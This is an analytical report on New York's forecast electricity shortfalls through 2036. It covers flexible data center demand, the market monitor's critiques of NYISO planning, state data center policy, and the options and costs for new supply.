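Each megawatt of data centers gives about 0.6 MW of relief. Headwaters Wire did not explain why the relief is less than a full megawatt. Location may explain part of it, because most of the sites are upstate. Popa and Burrell found that closing the 2036 gap would take 2,200 MW of new supply around Syracuse, compared with 1,850 MW spread across the state. At that ratio, 1,700 MW of data centers would give roughly 1,430 MW of relief, which still leaves more than 400 MW of the difference unexplained. Timing may also contribute, because the cuts cover only peak periods and some shortages in the simulation may fall outside them.

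If the cuts gave about the same relief in 2035 as in 2036, they would reduce the 2035 shortfall from 1,175 MW to about 175 MW. The shortage would then begin in 2035, two years later than in the base case. The delay would allow time to finish some projects that would otherwise arrive too late.

The cuts would help New York City much less, which has its own shortfall of 1,850 MW in 2036. A data center near Buffalo can free up power by shutting down, but the lines into the city may not have room to carry it. If the city adds about 2,000 MW of local supply to meet its own shortfall, that would probably end the statewide shortage too, and flexible data centers would avoid little construction. They would be more useful if the city relied on new transmission lines instead. Popa and Burrell doubted that upstate New York would have enough spare power to fill such lines, and data centers could provide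 some of that power by cutting their demand.

NYISO has relied on flexible customers before. Its 2024 assessment first found a possible statewide shortfall in 2034, then found none after NYISO changed its assumptions. RTO Insider's *NYISO: Large Load Flexibility Eliminates 2034 Shortfall Concern* attributed the change to flexible large loads. Some participants in NYISO's planning questioned that assumption, according to RTO Insider's *NYISO Extends Reliability Needs Assessment Comment Period*. The shortfall forecast in 2026 may therefore be the state's first partly because NYISO assumed in 2024 that large customers would be more flexible.

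### How a data center could use less power

A data center can draw less from the grid mainly by doing less computing, running on batteries or starting its backup generators.

Data centers can delay some of their computing. A company training an AI model can save its progress, pause for a few hours and resume. It can also slow its chips to use less power without stopping the work. Answering users' questions is harder to delay, but a company with several data centers may be able to send the requests to another region. That helps only if the other region has power to spare, which it may not during a heatwave, because a heatwave can cover much of the eastern United States.

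Batteries can keep the computers running during a shortage, but they would have to be large. The average shortage in the 2036 forecast lasts about 3.3 hours, so supplying 1,700 MW of data centers throughout would take about 5,600 MWh of storage. An 11-hour shortage, which can happen in New York's simulations, would take nearly 19,000 MWh. The batteries would also have to be full when the shortage began, and recharging them too early in the evening could prolong it.

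Most large data centers already have diesel generators in case the grid fails. These generators may be able to supply all the power a site needs, which makes them the quickest source of large cuts in grid demand. Pollution is the main obstacle. Federal air rules let owners run emergency engines for as long as a real power failure lasts, but generally allow only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. Owners can use up to 50 of those hours for some other purposes, but generally can't use them to earn money by relieving the grid. Doing that regularly usually requires a different permit and cleaner equipment.

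Diesel engines without modern controls also emit a lot of nitrogen oxides, the pollutant that led the state to limit its old gas turbines. Running them a few hours a year at upstate sites would do less harm than running them often in the city, but regulators would have to allow it before NYISO could count on it.

### What a field trial and a national study found

The best-known trial took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Emerald AI, which makes software to control data centers' power use, ran it with the local utility, Salt River Project, and other partners on a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers sorted computing jobs by how much delay each could tolerate. When demand on the local grid was high, the software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs and left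 the urgent ones alone. The cluster's power use fell by 25% for three hours, and the jobs stayed within the agreed limits on performance.

The trial showed that software alone can cut power use by a useful amount for about as long as the average shortage in NYISO's 2036 forecast. But the trial's chips would have drawn a few hundred kilowatts at most, compared with the 1,700 MW of data centers in New York's forecast. The researchers also chose the mix of jobs, and a commercial site full of urgent work might have fewer jobs it could pause.

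A 25% cut is also much smaller than the one in NYISO's scenario, if NYISO assumed that the data centers would shut down completely at peak times. Applied to all 1,700 MW, it would reduce demand by 425 MW. If each megawatt cut still lowered the need by 0.6 MW, the 2036 need would fall by about 250 MW, to 1,600 MW. Closing more of the gap would take batteries, generators or deeper cuts in computing.

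In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues took hourly demand on 22 large US grids, including New York's, and added to each an imaginary customer that used the same amount of power around the clock. They assumed that whenever the total would have exceeded the grid's past seasonal peak, the customer cut its use by enough to stay below it. They then calculated how large the customer could be before these cuts took away a given share of its yearly electricity.

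| Share of its yearly electricity the new customer gives up | New demand the 22 grids could serve | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76,000 MW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98,000 MW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126,000 MW | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. In practice, most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

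The study is right in its main point, that grids built for a few extreme hours have room for more customers the rest of the time. But Norris and colleagues assumed that a grid that had met a certain peak in the past could meet it again, and NYISO doubts this. If New York loses 2,600 MW of aging plants, it may be unable to serve its old peak even without new data centers. The study also didn't test whether transmission lines could deliver the power. Its results support connecting flexible customers, but they don't show that New York can do so without replacing old plants.

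### How often New York would need the cuts

A company deciding whether to accept interruptions needs to know how many to expect. That depends on how far into the emergency procedures operators would interrupt its power. The table uses Popa and Burrell's preliminary results for the average number of days on which supply still falls short at different points in those procedures.

| When data centers would have to cut | Days a year, 2033 | Days a year, 2036 |
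|---|---|---|
| Before any other emergency step | 6.8 | 21.5 |
| Just before emergency imports | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| After every other step | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If data centers were interrupted last, they would face about two hours of interruptions a year on average in 2036, and none in most years. If they were interrupted first, they would face at least 70 hours, assuming each day's interruption lasted as long as an average shortage. That would exceed the 50 hours that emergency engines may run for purposes other than testing and emergencies.

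Calling on data centers last would be cheapest for them but riskiest for everyone else. Operators would have used up nearly all their other options by then, so if a site failed to respond, ordinary customers could lose power. Calling on data centers earlier would give operators time to see who had responded. It would also reduce New York's dependence on emergency imports, which NYISO expects to shrink.

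Cuts on this scale would also be new. NYISO currently counts on 593 MW of cuts from customers enrolled in its emergency program. The scenario adds nearly three times as much from one industry, and many of the sites might use similar software or have the same few tenants, so they could all fail to respond for the same reason. The scenario helps only if the reductions are dependable, as the FingerLakes1.com article *When data centers use power could shape New York's grid shortfall* pointed out.

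### Why companies want uninterrupted power

Patton and colleagues at the market monitor found that some companies seeking to connect to the grid, such as cryptocurrency miners, were willing to cut their use when power was expensive. AI data centers and advanced factories, the largest categories, generally weren't.

The companies have a reasonable case for running without interruption. Suppose a data center has $30 million of computing equipment for each megawatt it draws, and replaces the equipment every five years. An idle hour then wastes about $685 of equipment per megawatt, many times what the electricity normally costs, so a high power price alone won't persuade the owner to stop. The owner may also have promised its own customers continuous service, and an interruption at the wrong moment could cost far more than the lost hours.

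But owners might change their minds if accepting interruptions let them open sooner. A company that opened a year earlier would gain 8,760 hours of computing and lose perhaps 20 hours in each later year, which would be an excellent trade for many companies.

New York doesn't yet have separate connection rules for customers willing to be interrupted, as Patton and colleagues noted in October 2025. These customers could face the same wait and the same bill for grid upgrades as those who want guaranteed service, so they have little reason to volunteer. In March 2026, LeeVanSchaick called for connection agreements that clearly distinguish firm customers, who are entitled to power at all times, from non-firm customers, whom operators can cut off. LeeVanSchaick also wanted NYISO to report how new sites would affect the high-voltage grid before those sites received permission to connect.

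Clearly separating firm from non-firm demand would also help forecasters. NYISO could leave non-firm demand out of the peak that the state must have enough supply to meet, as long as the utility could disconnect a site that failed to cut its use when asked. A company's general statement that it intends to be flexible is much less useful, because its plans may change when it signs a new tenant.

Patton and colleagues also found weaknesses in the program through which customers sell cuts in demand to NYISO:

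- Participants have weak incentives to follow an instruction to cut.
- A site can offer to cut more power than it is using at the time.
- NYISO measures a site's availability across all hours equally. A site that was unavailable in the 50 worst hours of a six-month season could still score almost 99%.
- Participants can't specify how much notice they need or what it costs them to stop, as a power plant can when it offers to start.

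Another rule encourages customers to cut their power use during one summer hour rather than whenever supply may run short. How much capacity an electricity supplier must pay for depends on how much power its customers used in the previous summer's peak hour. A data center that guesses that hour correctly can lower its supplier's obligation by shutting down briefly, without joining NYISO's program. It might then run at full power during every other hour when a shortage is likely, including in winter.

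These problems come from rules rather than technology, and NYISO planned to work on several of them in 2026. Even partial success would help. Patton and colleagues thought a minority of large customers could provide substantial relief. A few big sites could cover the 225 MW in 2033.

They also expected high prices to slow data center construction or lead more owners to build their own generators. By 2026 the market monitor was less confident that high prices would hold back companies racing to build for AI. If that newer view is right, New York can't rely on prices alone and needs clear conditions in connection agreements.

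### The state's review of connections and costs

The New York Public Service Commission can set many of those conditions, because the contract to connect a large site is between the company and a utility that the Commission regulates. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced Energize NY Development, an initiative to connect large customers faster while making data centers pay their share. The Commission opened its review on 12 February with the *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026).

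The Commission already follows the "beneficiary pays" principle, under which new customers cover the cost of grid upgrades that directly benefit them. This is easiest to apply to a wire that serves a single site. It is harder with a shortage of power plants, because every customer's demand contributes to the shortage and higher capacity prices affect everyone.

For data centers, the Commission said it might require:

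- on-site generation or storage;
- cuts in demand when the grid needs them;
- long-term contracts, which would protect other customers if a company left early;
- new charges or a different division of costs.

It treats data centers differently from factories, arguing that they often create fewer jobs and less economic development. That distinction could matter for reliability, because a megawatt has much the same effect on the grid whoever uses it, and the forecast includes about 1,000 MW of factories. But a chip factory may be harder to interrupt than a data center, so stricter rules for data centers could make practical sense even if the economic argument were wrong.

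In 2018 the Commission let upstate municipal utilities charge separate rates to cryptocurrency mines and other customers that use a lot of power in a small space. Those utilities receive a limited amount of cheap hydropower and have to buy more expensive power when it runs out. Without the separate rates, existing customers would have shared the extra cost. A statewide rule would have a similar purpose but would be harder to design.

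Utilities can't simply turn new customers away, because state law requires them to serve a building within 100 feet of an existing line once the owner has applied and paid. The Commission is reviewing how utilities apply such rules to very large sites. It also asked for advice on how to verify a project's expected demand before including it in long-term forecasts, which is one of the weakest parts of NYISO's forecast.

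The Commission told its staff to hold a public technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish a paper with recommendations by 12 February 2027. It can extend both deadlines. Binding rules would come later, so NYISO's November assessment could not include a state requirement that data centers be flexible.

Federal regulators are also pressing for changes. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission found problems with how grid operators connect large customers. Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Five regional grid operators had submitted proposals by 19 November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Federal rules could speed up the creation of a separate category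 for interruptible customers, but they could also overlap with the state's decisions.

### The one-year pause and local restrictions

On 14 July 2026, Hochul ordered a pause of up to one year in state environmental permits for large new data centers. It covers those over 50 MW that don't yet have permits, according to The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). The pause was the country's first statewide moratorium of its kind, the Associated Press reported in News 12's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

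The legislature had passed its own bill with a one-year moratorium in June, but Hochul chose to act alone, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Burns (2026) reported in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, would also require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. That might reduce emissions without doing much for reliability, because a company could meet a yearly target with solar power produced at midday and still draw its full demand from the grid during an evening shortage.

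Hochul also said she would seek to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers (governor's press release, carried by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Business groups objected that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

The order also called for a review of data centers' effects. On 17 September the Public Service Commission published a draft list of subjects to study, including energy use, water, noise, air quality and effects on electricity customers. The FingerLakes1.com article *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reported that State Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators wanted a 120-day comment period and five public hearings. Granting their request could improve the review but might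 also make it harder to finish before the pause ends.

Several local governments in the Finger Lakes region have considered restricting data centers. A local ban can stop a project, but the company may move to another town, in which case the state's total demand would hardly change.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| State review of connection rules and costs | Open since February, with staff recommendations due by February 2027 |
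| Environmental review of data centers | Draft scope published in September |
| Pause in state permits for data centers over 50 MW | In force until July 2027 at the latest |
| Responsible Data Center Development Act | Passed by the legislature in June, on hold during the pause as of July |
| Repeal of sales tax exemptions | Announced by the governor in July as a legislative goal |
| Restrictions in the Finger Lakes | Under discussion by local governments |

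The pause alone is unlikely to reduce the forecast shortfall much. NYISO's preliminary results, published nine days after Hochul's order, included about 2,700 MW of new large loads by 2036, and the final assessment kept the same total. Most of the growth in its earlier forecast came before 2031, so a site that opens a year late would usually still be running by 2033. The pause would make a bigger difference if companies abandoned projects because of it, or if the state used the time to require new data centers to cut their demand when power is short.

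## How far forecasts like this can be trusted

A forecast shortfall is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. NYISO expects New York's summer peak to be about 32,000 MW in 2027–28. A 1% error in a figure that size is 320 MW, enough to eliminate the 225 MW shortfall forecast for 2033 or more than double it. The 1,850 MW shortfall forecast for 2036 is nearly 6% of the same peak, so only one very large error or several smaller ones in the same direction would eliminate it.

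### The need that disappeared in 2025

The 2024 assessment declared a need in New York City of 17 MW in 2033 and 97 MW in 2034. In May 2025, NYISO lowered its ten-year forecast of the city's demand by 200 MW, more than twice the 2034 deficiency. This eliminated the need, so NYISO never asked for proposals to meet it, according to its February 2026 report to NYSRC.

The forecast again shows a need in the city, of 400 MW in 2032. The new deduction for aging plants may have done more than higher demand to bring that need back, so its return doesn't prove the 2025 cut was a mistake.

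At least one change since 2024 has improved the outlook. The 2024 assessment assumed that about 6,400 MW of gas plants would have no fuel at the winter peak, compared with about 5,400 MW in 2026. With the older figure, the winter risk NYISO announced for 2036 would probably be higher.

The city's newly forecast shortfall is less likely than the earlier one to disappear with a small change in assumptions. Another 200 MW cut in demand would halve the 2032 shortfall but still leave the city about 1,650 MW short in 2036.

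### Comparing forecasts with what happened

New York set its record peak of 33,956 MW in 2013. NYISO's forecast for 2026 was 7% lower, partly because it assumed normal weather, while the record came in a heatwave. A planner who had expected demand to grow by 1% a year from the 2013 peak would have predicted about 38,600 MW by 2026, which would have been thousands of megawatts too high.

PJM, the neighboring grid operator, has had a similar history. Its record peak of 165,000 MW, set in 2006, still stood in 2025. That year PJM forecast that its summer peak would rise by about 70,000 MW over 15 years, to 220,000 MW, according to *Planning*, a chapter of its annual report. That would be an increase of almost half from the implied starting point of about 150,000 MW.

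These flat years are a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend. They are a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of data center demand, because forecasters add data centers project by project.

Warnings about supply are even harder to check, because NYISO acts on them. In 2023 it forecast that New York City would be short of power from summer 2025, and it kept the Gowanus and Narrows barges open to prevent that. A 2025 study estimated that the city would have a margin of 50 to 230 MW that summer with the barges and a shortfall of 281 to 461 MW without them. The later study supports the earlier warning, but both used NYISO's planning assumptions, and nobody can say whether the city would have lost power without the barges.

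### The 2025 plan and its 10,000 MW extreme

NYISO published its latest ten-year reliability plan on 21 November 2025, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle's summary, *New York State Grid Operator's 10-Year Planning Report Identifies Narrowing Reliability Margins* (2025). The plan declared no Reliability Need through 2034, but NYISO warned that this did not mean the state would have enough power. In its announcement, NYISO (2025) blamed three trends: the growth of large loads, the aging of existing plants, and a lack of new plants that operators can turn on when needed.

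The planners had also tested many combinations of assumptions, which they called plausible futures. Most led to significant shortages within ten years. In some, growing demand and the loss of old plants left the state more than 4,000 MW short by the early 2030s, and in the worst, the shortfall reached about 10,000 MW by 2034.

No single assumption could produce a 10,000 MW shortage. The 2024 assessment found almost no surplus left in 2034, and the plan deducted nearly 3,000 MW for aging plants, which would account for less than a third of the shortage. The rest would have to come from other setbacks at the same time. The ones NYISO discussed were higher demand, late projects and lower imports.

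So many setbacks are unlikely to coincide by chance, but some have common causes. An AI boom could raise demand both in New York and in neighboring states, which would then have less power to export. An equipment shortage could delay dozens of power plants at once. The 10,000 MW figure is best read as a stress test and would be a poor basis for deciding how much to build.

In the plan, NYISO also questioned the reliability rule. It argued that planners were treating extraordinary steps as routine by counting on emergency measures, and it recommended additional tests based on normal operating conditions. Patton and colleagues at the market monitor opposed any limit on the use of emergency measures because they saw no clear reliability reason for one. Customers barely notice a small voltage reduction, so it makes little sense to pay as much to avoid one as to avoid a blackout.

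The disagreement over which reliability rule to use could matter more than the demand forecast. In NYISO's preliminary results, the state would need emergency measures on 4.8 days in 2032 even though it would meet the current rule that year. Under a rule that allowed only one such day every ten years, New York would have a large shortfall well before most of the new data centers opened.

### The market monitor's case against pessimistic planning

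Patton and colleagues set out their objection in October 2025, in their comments on the plan. It has six steps:

1. When supply gets tight, the price that plant owners receive for capacity rises.
2. People respond. Owners repair old plants, and neighboring regions sell more power to New York. Developers postpone data centers or bring their own generators, and state officials slow down new connections or electrification programs.
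3. A forecast that ignores these responses will overstate the shortage.
4. Private developers won't build for a shortage they consider unlikely, so NYISO has to turn to regulated projects or special contracts, which customers pay for.
5. NYISO sizes those projects for the pessimistic case. In the more likely case they create a surplus, which pushes capacity prices down.
6. Low prices discourage maintenance and investment. More plants close, and NYISO needs still more special contracts.

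They concluded that NYISO should leave out of its forecast any demand that would appear only if the state had spare capacity. Suppose regulators would let a 500 MW data center connect only if there were enough power for it. If NYISO counts that data center as certain, the forecast shows a shortage, and the state may order a power plant to fix it. The new plant then provides enough power for the data center to connect. Existing customers could end up paying for growth that would otherwise have been delayed.

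The argument is strongest for existing plants, because an owner can respond quickly to a higher price by, for example, fixing a boiler. It is weaker for new plants, because capacity prices rise most when a shortage is close and a new plant can take years to plan and build. Patton and colleagues acknowledged that short-term prices might not provide the long-term income that suppliers need.

For data centers, the evidence that people react to such forecasts is mixed. By 2026 even the monitor doubted that high prices would deter companies racing to build for AI. State officials did respond that year by reviewing connection rules and pausing permits for one year, so assuming that nobody reacts would be too pessimistic. Yet NYISO's forecast of large loads hardly changed.

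The objection is stronger against the 2026 assessment than against the plan it first addressed, because the base case now includes the aging rule.

### Two official answers for the same summer

The monitor had better evidence for a related complaint, that NYISO's planners and its capacity market use different assumptions. *MMU Comments on 2024 RNA* (Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Coscia, 2024) found that the planners required 743 MW more capacity in New York City for 2025–26 than the market did. The planners used a higher demand forecast and assumed more breakdowns.

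Patton and colleagues estimated that adding 743 MW to the market's requirement would raise the city's capacity price by about $150 per kilowatt a year, which would earn the owner of a 100 MW plant an extra $15 million annually. In summer 2025, by the market's measure, the city had a surplus of 620 MW, but its planning margin was no more than 230 MW even with the barges. Plant owners were therefore paid as if the city had plenty of power, although NYISO was keeping the old barges open to avoid a shortage.

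The problem has continued. In *MMU Comments on the 2025 Q3 Short Term Assessment of Reliability (STAR)* (Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Coscia, 2025), the monitor noted that NYISO would keep up to 1,130 MW in the city and 254 MW on Long Island through contracts outside the market.

This mismatch could mean that the planners are too pessimistic or that the market's assumptions are too optimistic, as the monitor itself suspected of the assumptions about breakdowns. NYISO could remove the mismatch by raising the market requirement, which would give owners more reason to keep their plants running but would also raise customers' bills.

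### What it costs to wait, and to overbuild

NYISO accepts part of the criticism. In *Reliability Planning Process* (Lin and Altman, 2026), its planners said putting the most conservative assumptions into a single base case could overstate the risk and lead the state to build too much. They worry most about time, because NYISO can't control many obstacles that delay new supply.

New York City's recent experience supports that concern. No new plant could open in time for the shortage forecast for summer 2026, so NYISO had to rely mainly on the old barges.

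If New York built supply for a shortage that never came, customers could pay roughly $280 million a year, or about $14 per New Yorker, for little benefit. This estimate assumes 1,850 MW of reliable supply at $150 per kilowatt a year, using the monitor's price figure for illustration.

Even if the forecast is right, the benefit looks small on average. Meeting the rule in 2036 would prevent the loss of roughly 1,600 MWh a year, at a cost of more than $170 per kilowatt-hour, hundreds of times what a household normally pays. The case for building early therefore has to rest on factors this average leaves out. A long blackout in a heatwave can kill people, and demand could turn out much higher than the base case's single forecast. New plants might also be cheaper to run and cleaner than the ones they replace.

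An early warning is also easier to correct than a late one. NYISO dropped the 2024 need before anyone had built anything, at little cost. If it had missed a real need, it could not have recovered the lost years. This is a stronger argument for early warnings and early design work than for signing a 20-year contract as soon as a need appears.

### A proposal to plan for several futures

In February 2026 NYISO proposed a change that would make Reliability Needs less likely to appear in one study and disappear in the next. It could still declare a need from the base case, but could also declare one if a problem was "significant and persistent" in more than one scenario.

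NYISO would first set a range for each important assumption, such as demand, retirements and project delays. It would then run a quick analysis of many combinations, ask market participants for comments, and choose a few scenarios to study in detail. Six factors would determine whether a problem was serious enough:

- its size;
- how soon someone has to act;
- how severe the consequences would be;
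- how many scenarios it appears in;
- how many years it lasts;
- whether it depends on a single assumption.

Lin and Altman illustrated the idea with an imaginary shortage in New York City.

| Study | What changes | Result with the base case alone | Result with several scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 150 MW short in 2036 | Need of 150–500 MW in 2036 |
| 2027 | Demand forecast falls by 250 MW, imports by 100 MW | No need | Need of 100–350 MW, so NYISO picks a 300 MW project |
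| 2028 | A 350 MW plant retires, demand forecast falls by 100 MW | 250 MW short from 2034 | No need, because the project will open in 2034 |

Under the current rules, the need disappears in 2027 and comes back larger in 2028, with a year less to fix it. The disappearance resembles what happened to the city's real need in 2025.

But the example favors the proposal, because a large plant happens to retire just after NYISO picks the project. If the plant had stayed open, the city would have had about 100 MW to spare in 2028 without the project and 400 MW with it. Customers would have paid for 300 MW they didn't need, which is what the market monitor fears.

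The sixth factor would be a useful check on the 2026 results, because a need that depends mostly on the aging rule would look weaker under it. However, the factor would apply only to needs found through scenarios. Any violation in the base case would still count automatically, so the choice of base case assumptions would matter just as much.

NYISO had hoped the new rules would take effect by July 2026. RTO Insider's *NYISO Reliability Planning Process* describes a heated five-hour meeting where market participants pressed officials on how they would develop the scenarios. Participants from across the industry then asked for more time, and by early April NYISO had agreed to delay its formal proposal. The market monitor published comments on the planning process in May (Potomac Economics, *New York ISO*). When NYISO (2026) presented the preliminary results in July, it was still using only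 the base case to identify needs. The scenario with flexible data centers therefore had no formal effect on the needs NYISO announced in November.

### PJM's dispute over data centers

A disputed demand forecast directly affects electricity bills in PJM. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor asked PJM to postpone a capacity auction planned for December until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would endanger reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

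A PJM capacity auction buys enough supply to meet forecast demand, so a planned data center can raise everyone's costs before it opens, even if it never opens. PJM's monitor linked data centers to nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

PJM had also planned a separate purchase of 6,800 MW of supply because of data centers. Before it bought any, utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies then said the purchase could shrink by more than 90%, to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

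New York's forecast may be somewhat easier to check than PJM's. NYISO has its own queue for large loads and can follow the bigger projects directly, although it still has to judge which ones will succeed. PJM has no such queue and relies on utilities to report large loads. Twelve utilities proposed changes to PJM's forecast in September 2026, under new guidelines meant to give more weight to the likelihood that a project gets built, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

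New York also has more time to correct a mistake. The ten-year assessment doesn't set the amount of capacity that buyers must pay for each year, so an overstated forecast for 2036 has no immediate effect on bills. Customers would lose that protection once the state or a utility committed their money to a project based on the forecast.

### Who benefits from each reading

Owners of existing power plants benefit if people believe a shortage is coming, because that belief raises the plants' expected value. Their trade group, the Independent Power Producers of New York (IPPNY), welcomed the 2025 plan. IPPNY said old plants were much more likely to fail and called for better market signals and reforms to state law and regulation. It has also cited reliability in asking for a state hearing on New York's target of zero-emission electricity by 2040. In its filing, IPPNY raised the concern that investors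 won't rebuild old plants if they may have to close them by then.

However, those owners would lose out if utilities built the new supply. Utilities can usually recover the cost of approved projects from customers and earn a return on their investment, so a large declared need could give them more to build. IPPNY urged the Public Service Commission to keep its policy against utility-owned power plants, arguing that such plants would put more cost and risk on customers.

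Data center developers have reason to emphasize old plants as the cause of the shortage, since that weakens the case for making data centers cut their demand or pay special charges. Consumer advocates have reason to emphasize that some proposed data centers may never be built, because customers could pay for supply that nobody uses. But blackouts also hurt customers, so the advocates have reason to avoid a forecast that is too low.

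Environmental groups that oppose new gas plants benefit from a smaller forecast shortfall, and Earthjustice challenged the methods behind the 2025 plan. But a shortfall of 1,850 MW can strengthen the case for batteries, efficiency programs or limits on data centers, as well as new gas plants.

NYISO makes no profit from new plants, but people would probably blame it more for a blackout than for a surplus, so it has reason to be cautious. The market monitor doesn't own plants either. It reviews how well New York's markets work, so it may be quicker to notice the harm regulated projects do to those markets than the risk that prices fail to bring new supply in time.

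## What happens next and how the gap could be filled

NYISO will first check whether the three shortages remain once utilities and developers have updated their plans. If the shortages remain, it will ask for projects to fix them, and certain utilities will have to propose power lines as a fallback. NYISO can get a line started this way, but it can't make anyone build a power plant. Keeping some existing plants open could close the statewide gap in 2033. Closing the 2036 gap would also take new supply, and developers would have to start on much of it by about 2030.

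### From the assessment to a reliability plan

NYISO's board has almost certainly approved the assessment. NYISO's *New York Comprehensive System Planning Process* (2026), a draft revision of its planning rules, requires two committees of market participants to vote on a draft assessment before the board does. NYISO publishes the final version once the board has approved it, and the published version is dated 17 November. A day later, Headwaters Wire still described approval as a future step.

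The remaining steps are:

1. NYISO asks for updates to the base case, such as a new project or a delayed one.
2. If the needs remain, it asks for solutions. Developers have 60 days to respond, and NYISO can extend the deadline.
3. It tests whether each proposal is viable: whether the technology is practical, whether the developer has a credible way to get the land, and whether the project can be ready in time.
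4. It tests whether each proposal is sufficient to meet the need. It gives the sponsors of regulated projects 30 days to fix any problem and rejects those that still fall short.
5. It publishes the results in the 2027–2036 Comprehensive Reliability Plan.

A need could disappear at the first step, as New York City's did in 2025. The last plan came out in November of the year after its assessment. At that pace, the next one would come out in late 2027, less than five years before the local shortages begin.

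### Market projects and the utilities' backstop

NYISO looks first for market-based solutions, which developers carry out at their own financial risk. These solutions can be power plants, batteries, private transmission lines or programs that pay customers to use less power. Con Edison and the other utilities NYISO has named must each propose a regulated backstop, a project that goes ahead if the market doesn't provide enough. The utility can recover the cost of its backstop from customers. Other developers can offer regulated alternatives.

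The utilities must propose transmission projects, but proposing power plants or batteries is optional. This is a serious weakness, because NYISO has concluded that lines within the state can't resolve the statewide shortage by themselves. A line to another region could help if that region had power to sell.

NYISO's *OATT Att Y Reliability Planning Process* (2025) sets the rules for starting a backstop. Each regulated project has a trigger date, the latest date work can start for the project to be ready in time. A four-year project to meet a need in summer 2032 has a trigger date in summer 2028. NYISO starts the backstop on that date if the need still exists and market projects aren't progressing quickly enough.

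NYISO acts only on trigger dates within 36 months of presenting its viability results. If it presented them in mid-2027, it could wait for a later planning cycle before starting any project that takes less than two years. Con Edison's proposed underground cable could help in 2036 but would come years too late for 2032.

NYISO can halt a backstop project if market projects can meet the need or the need disappears. Customers then pay what the utility has already spent, plus the cost of winding the project down. Once the backstop has regulatory approval, a new market project no longer stops it, so customers may pay for a line they could have done without.

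Government agencies decide which regulated plants and batteries get built. If nothing can be ready in time, NYISO asks for a temporary "gap solution". That would probably mean keeping old plants open, much as NYISO has done with the Brooklyn barges.

### Who pays

| Type of project | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Market-based | The developer, which hopes to earn the money back from sales |
| Regulated transmission | Customers in the zones that contribute to the shortage |
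| Regulated plants, batteries and demand cuts | Set under state law, usually utility customers |

NYISO's *OATT Att Y Cost Allocation and Cost Recovery* (2025) gives a formula for transmission that addresses a shortage of supply. NYISO first charges any zone that lacks enough capacity to meet its own local requirement. It divides the cost of a remaining statewide need in proportion to:

peak demand × (1 + statewide reserve margin − local requirement)

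Suppose two areas each have a peak demand of 10,000 MW and the statewide margin is 24.5%. One must have local capacity equal to 80% of its peak, and the other has no local requirement. The formula gives 4,450 for the first area and 12,450 for the second, so the first pays 26% of the cost and the second 74%. Areas that already have to buy a lot of local capacity, such as New York City, therefore pay a smaller share of the cost of a statewide fix than their share of demand.

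### The supply options compared

The table compares the main options. Its lead times are rough estimates based largely on recent projects. Its costs cover construction only and are given per kilowatt of perfect capacity. They assume round figures for US projects: $1,500 per kilowatt for solar and four-hour batteries, $2,000 for land-based wind, $2,200 for gas and $6,000 for offshore wind. Building in New York City would generally cost more.

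| Option | Possible size | Lead time | Cost per perfect kW | Ready by 2033? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep old plants open | 517 MW of state-owned turbines, plus some of the 2,600 MW deducted for age | Months to a few years | Repairs only | Likely |
| Rebuild old gas plants | 819 MW proposed at Gowanus | 5 to 7 years | $2,300 | Possible |
| Gas plants on new sites | None in the current connection study | 7 years or more | $2,300, plus any pipeline | Unlikely |
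| Four-hour batteries | Part of 9,122 MW of stand-alone storage under study | 3 to 5 years | $1,800 | Likely for some |
| Land-based wind and solar | About 2,500 MW under study | 4 to 7 years | $10,000 or more | Likely for some |
| New offshore wind | About 2,600 MW under study | About 10 years | $14,000 | Unlikely |
| Line from another region | 1,250 MW for a line like Champlain Hudson | 10 years or more | $4,800, summer only | Unlikely |
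| Nuclear | 5,000 MW planned | 10 to 15 years | $17,000 | No |

The cost column makes wind, solar and nuclear plants look worse than they are, because they produce electricity throughout the year and can earn most of their income from selling it. But it does show why they are an expensive way to cover a few dozen hours of tight supply.

### Old plants and new gas turbines

The New York Power Authority's small gas plants are the easiest source of extra supply, because they already exist and state law allows them to stay open if the grid needs them. Almost all of the forecast risk in 2033 is in summer, when the plants should be able to get gas. If they were out of service 5% of the time, their 517 MW of capacity would provide about 490 MW, more than twice the 2033 gap. The statewide shortage would then begin in 2034. Most of the plants are in New York City, so they would also cover much of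 the city's 400 MW shortfall in 2032.

Keeping the larger steam turbines running is harder because they need more repairs and the time available for them is shrinking. LeeVanSchaick found that owners of most units could now schedule long outages in only six months of the year, down from nine, because winter has become riskier. Nearly 2,000 MW of plants that burn oil, or both oil and gas, were out for planned work during the winter of 2024–25. Old plants that stay open may therefore be unavailable when New York needs them.

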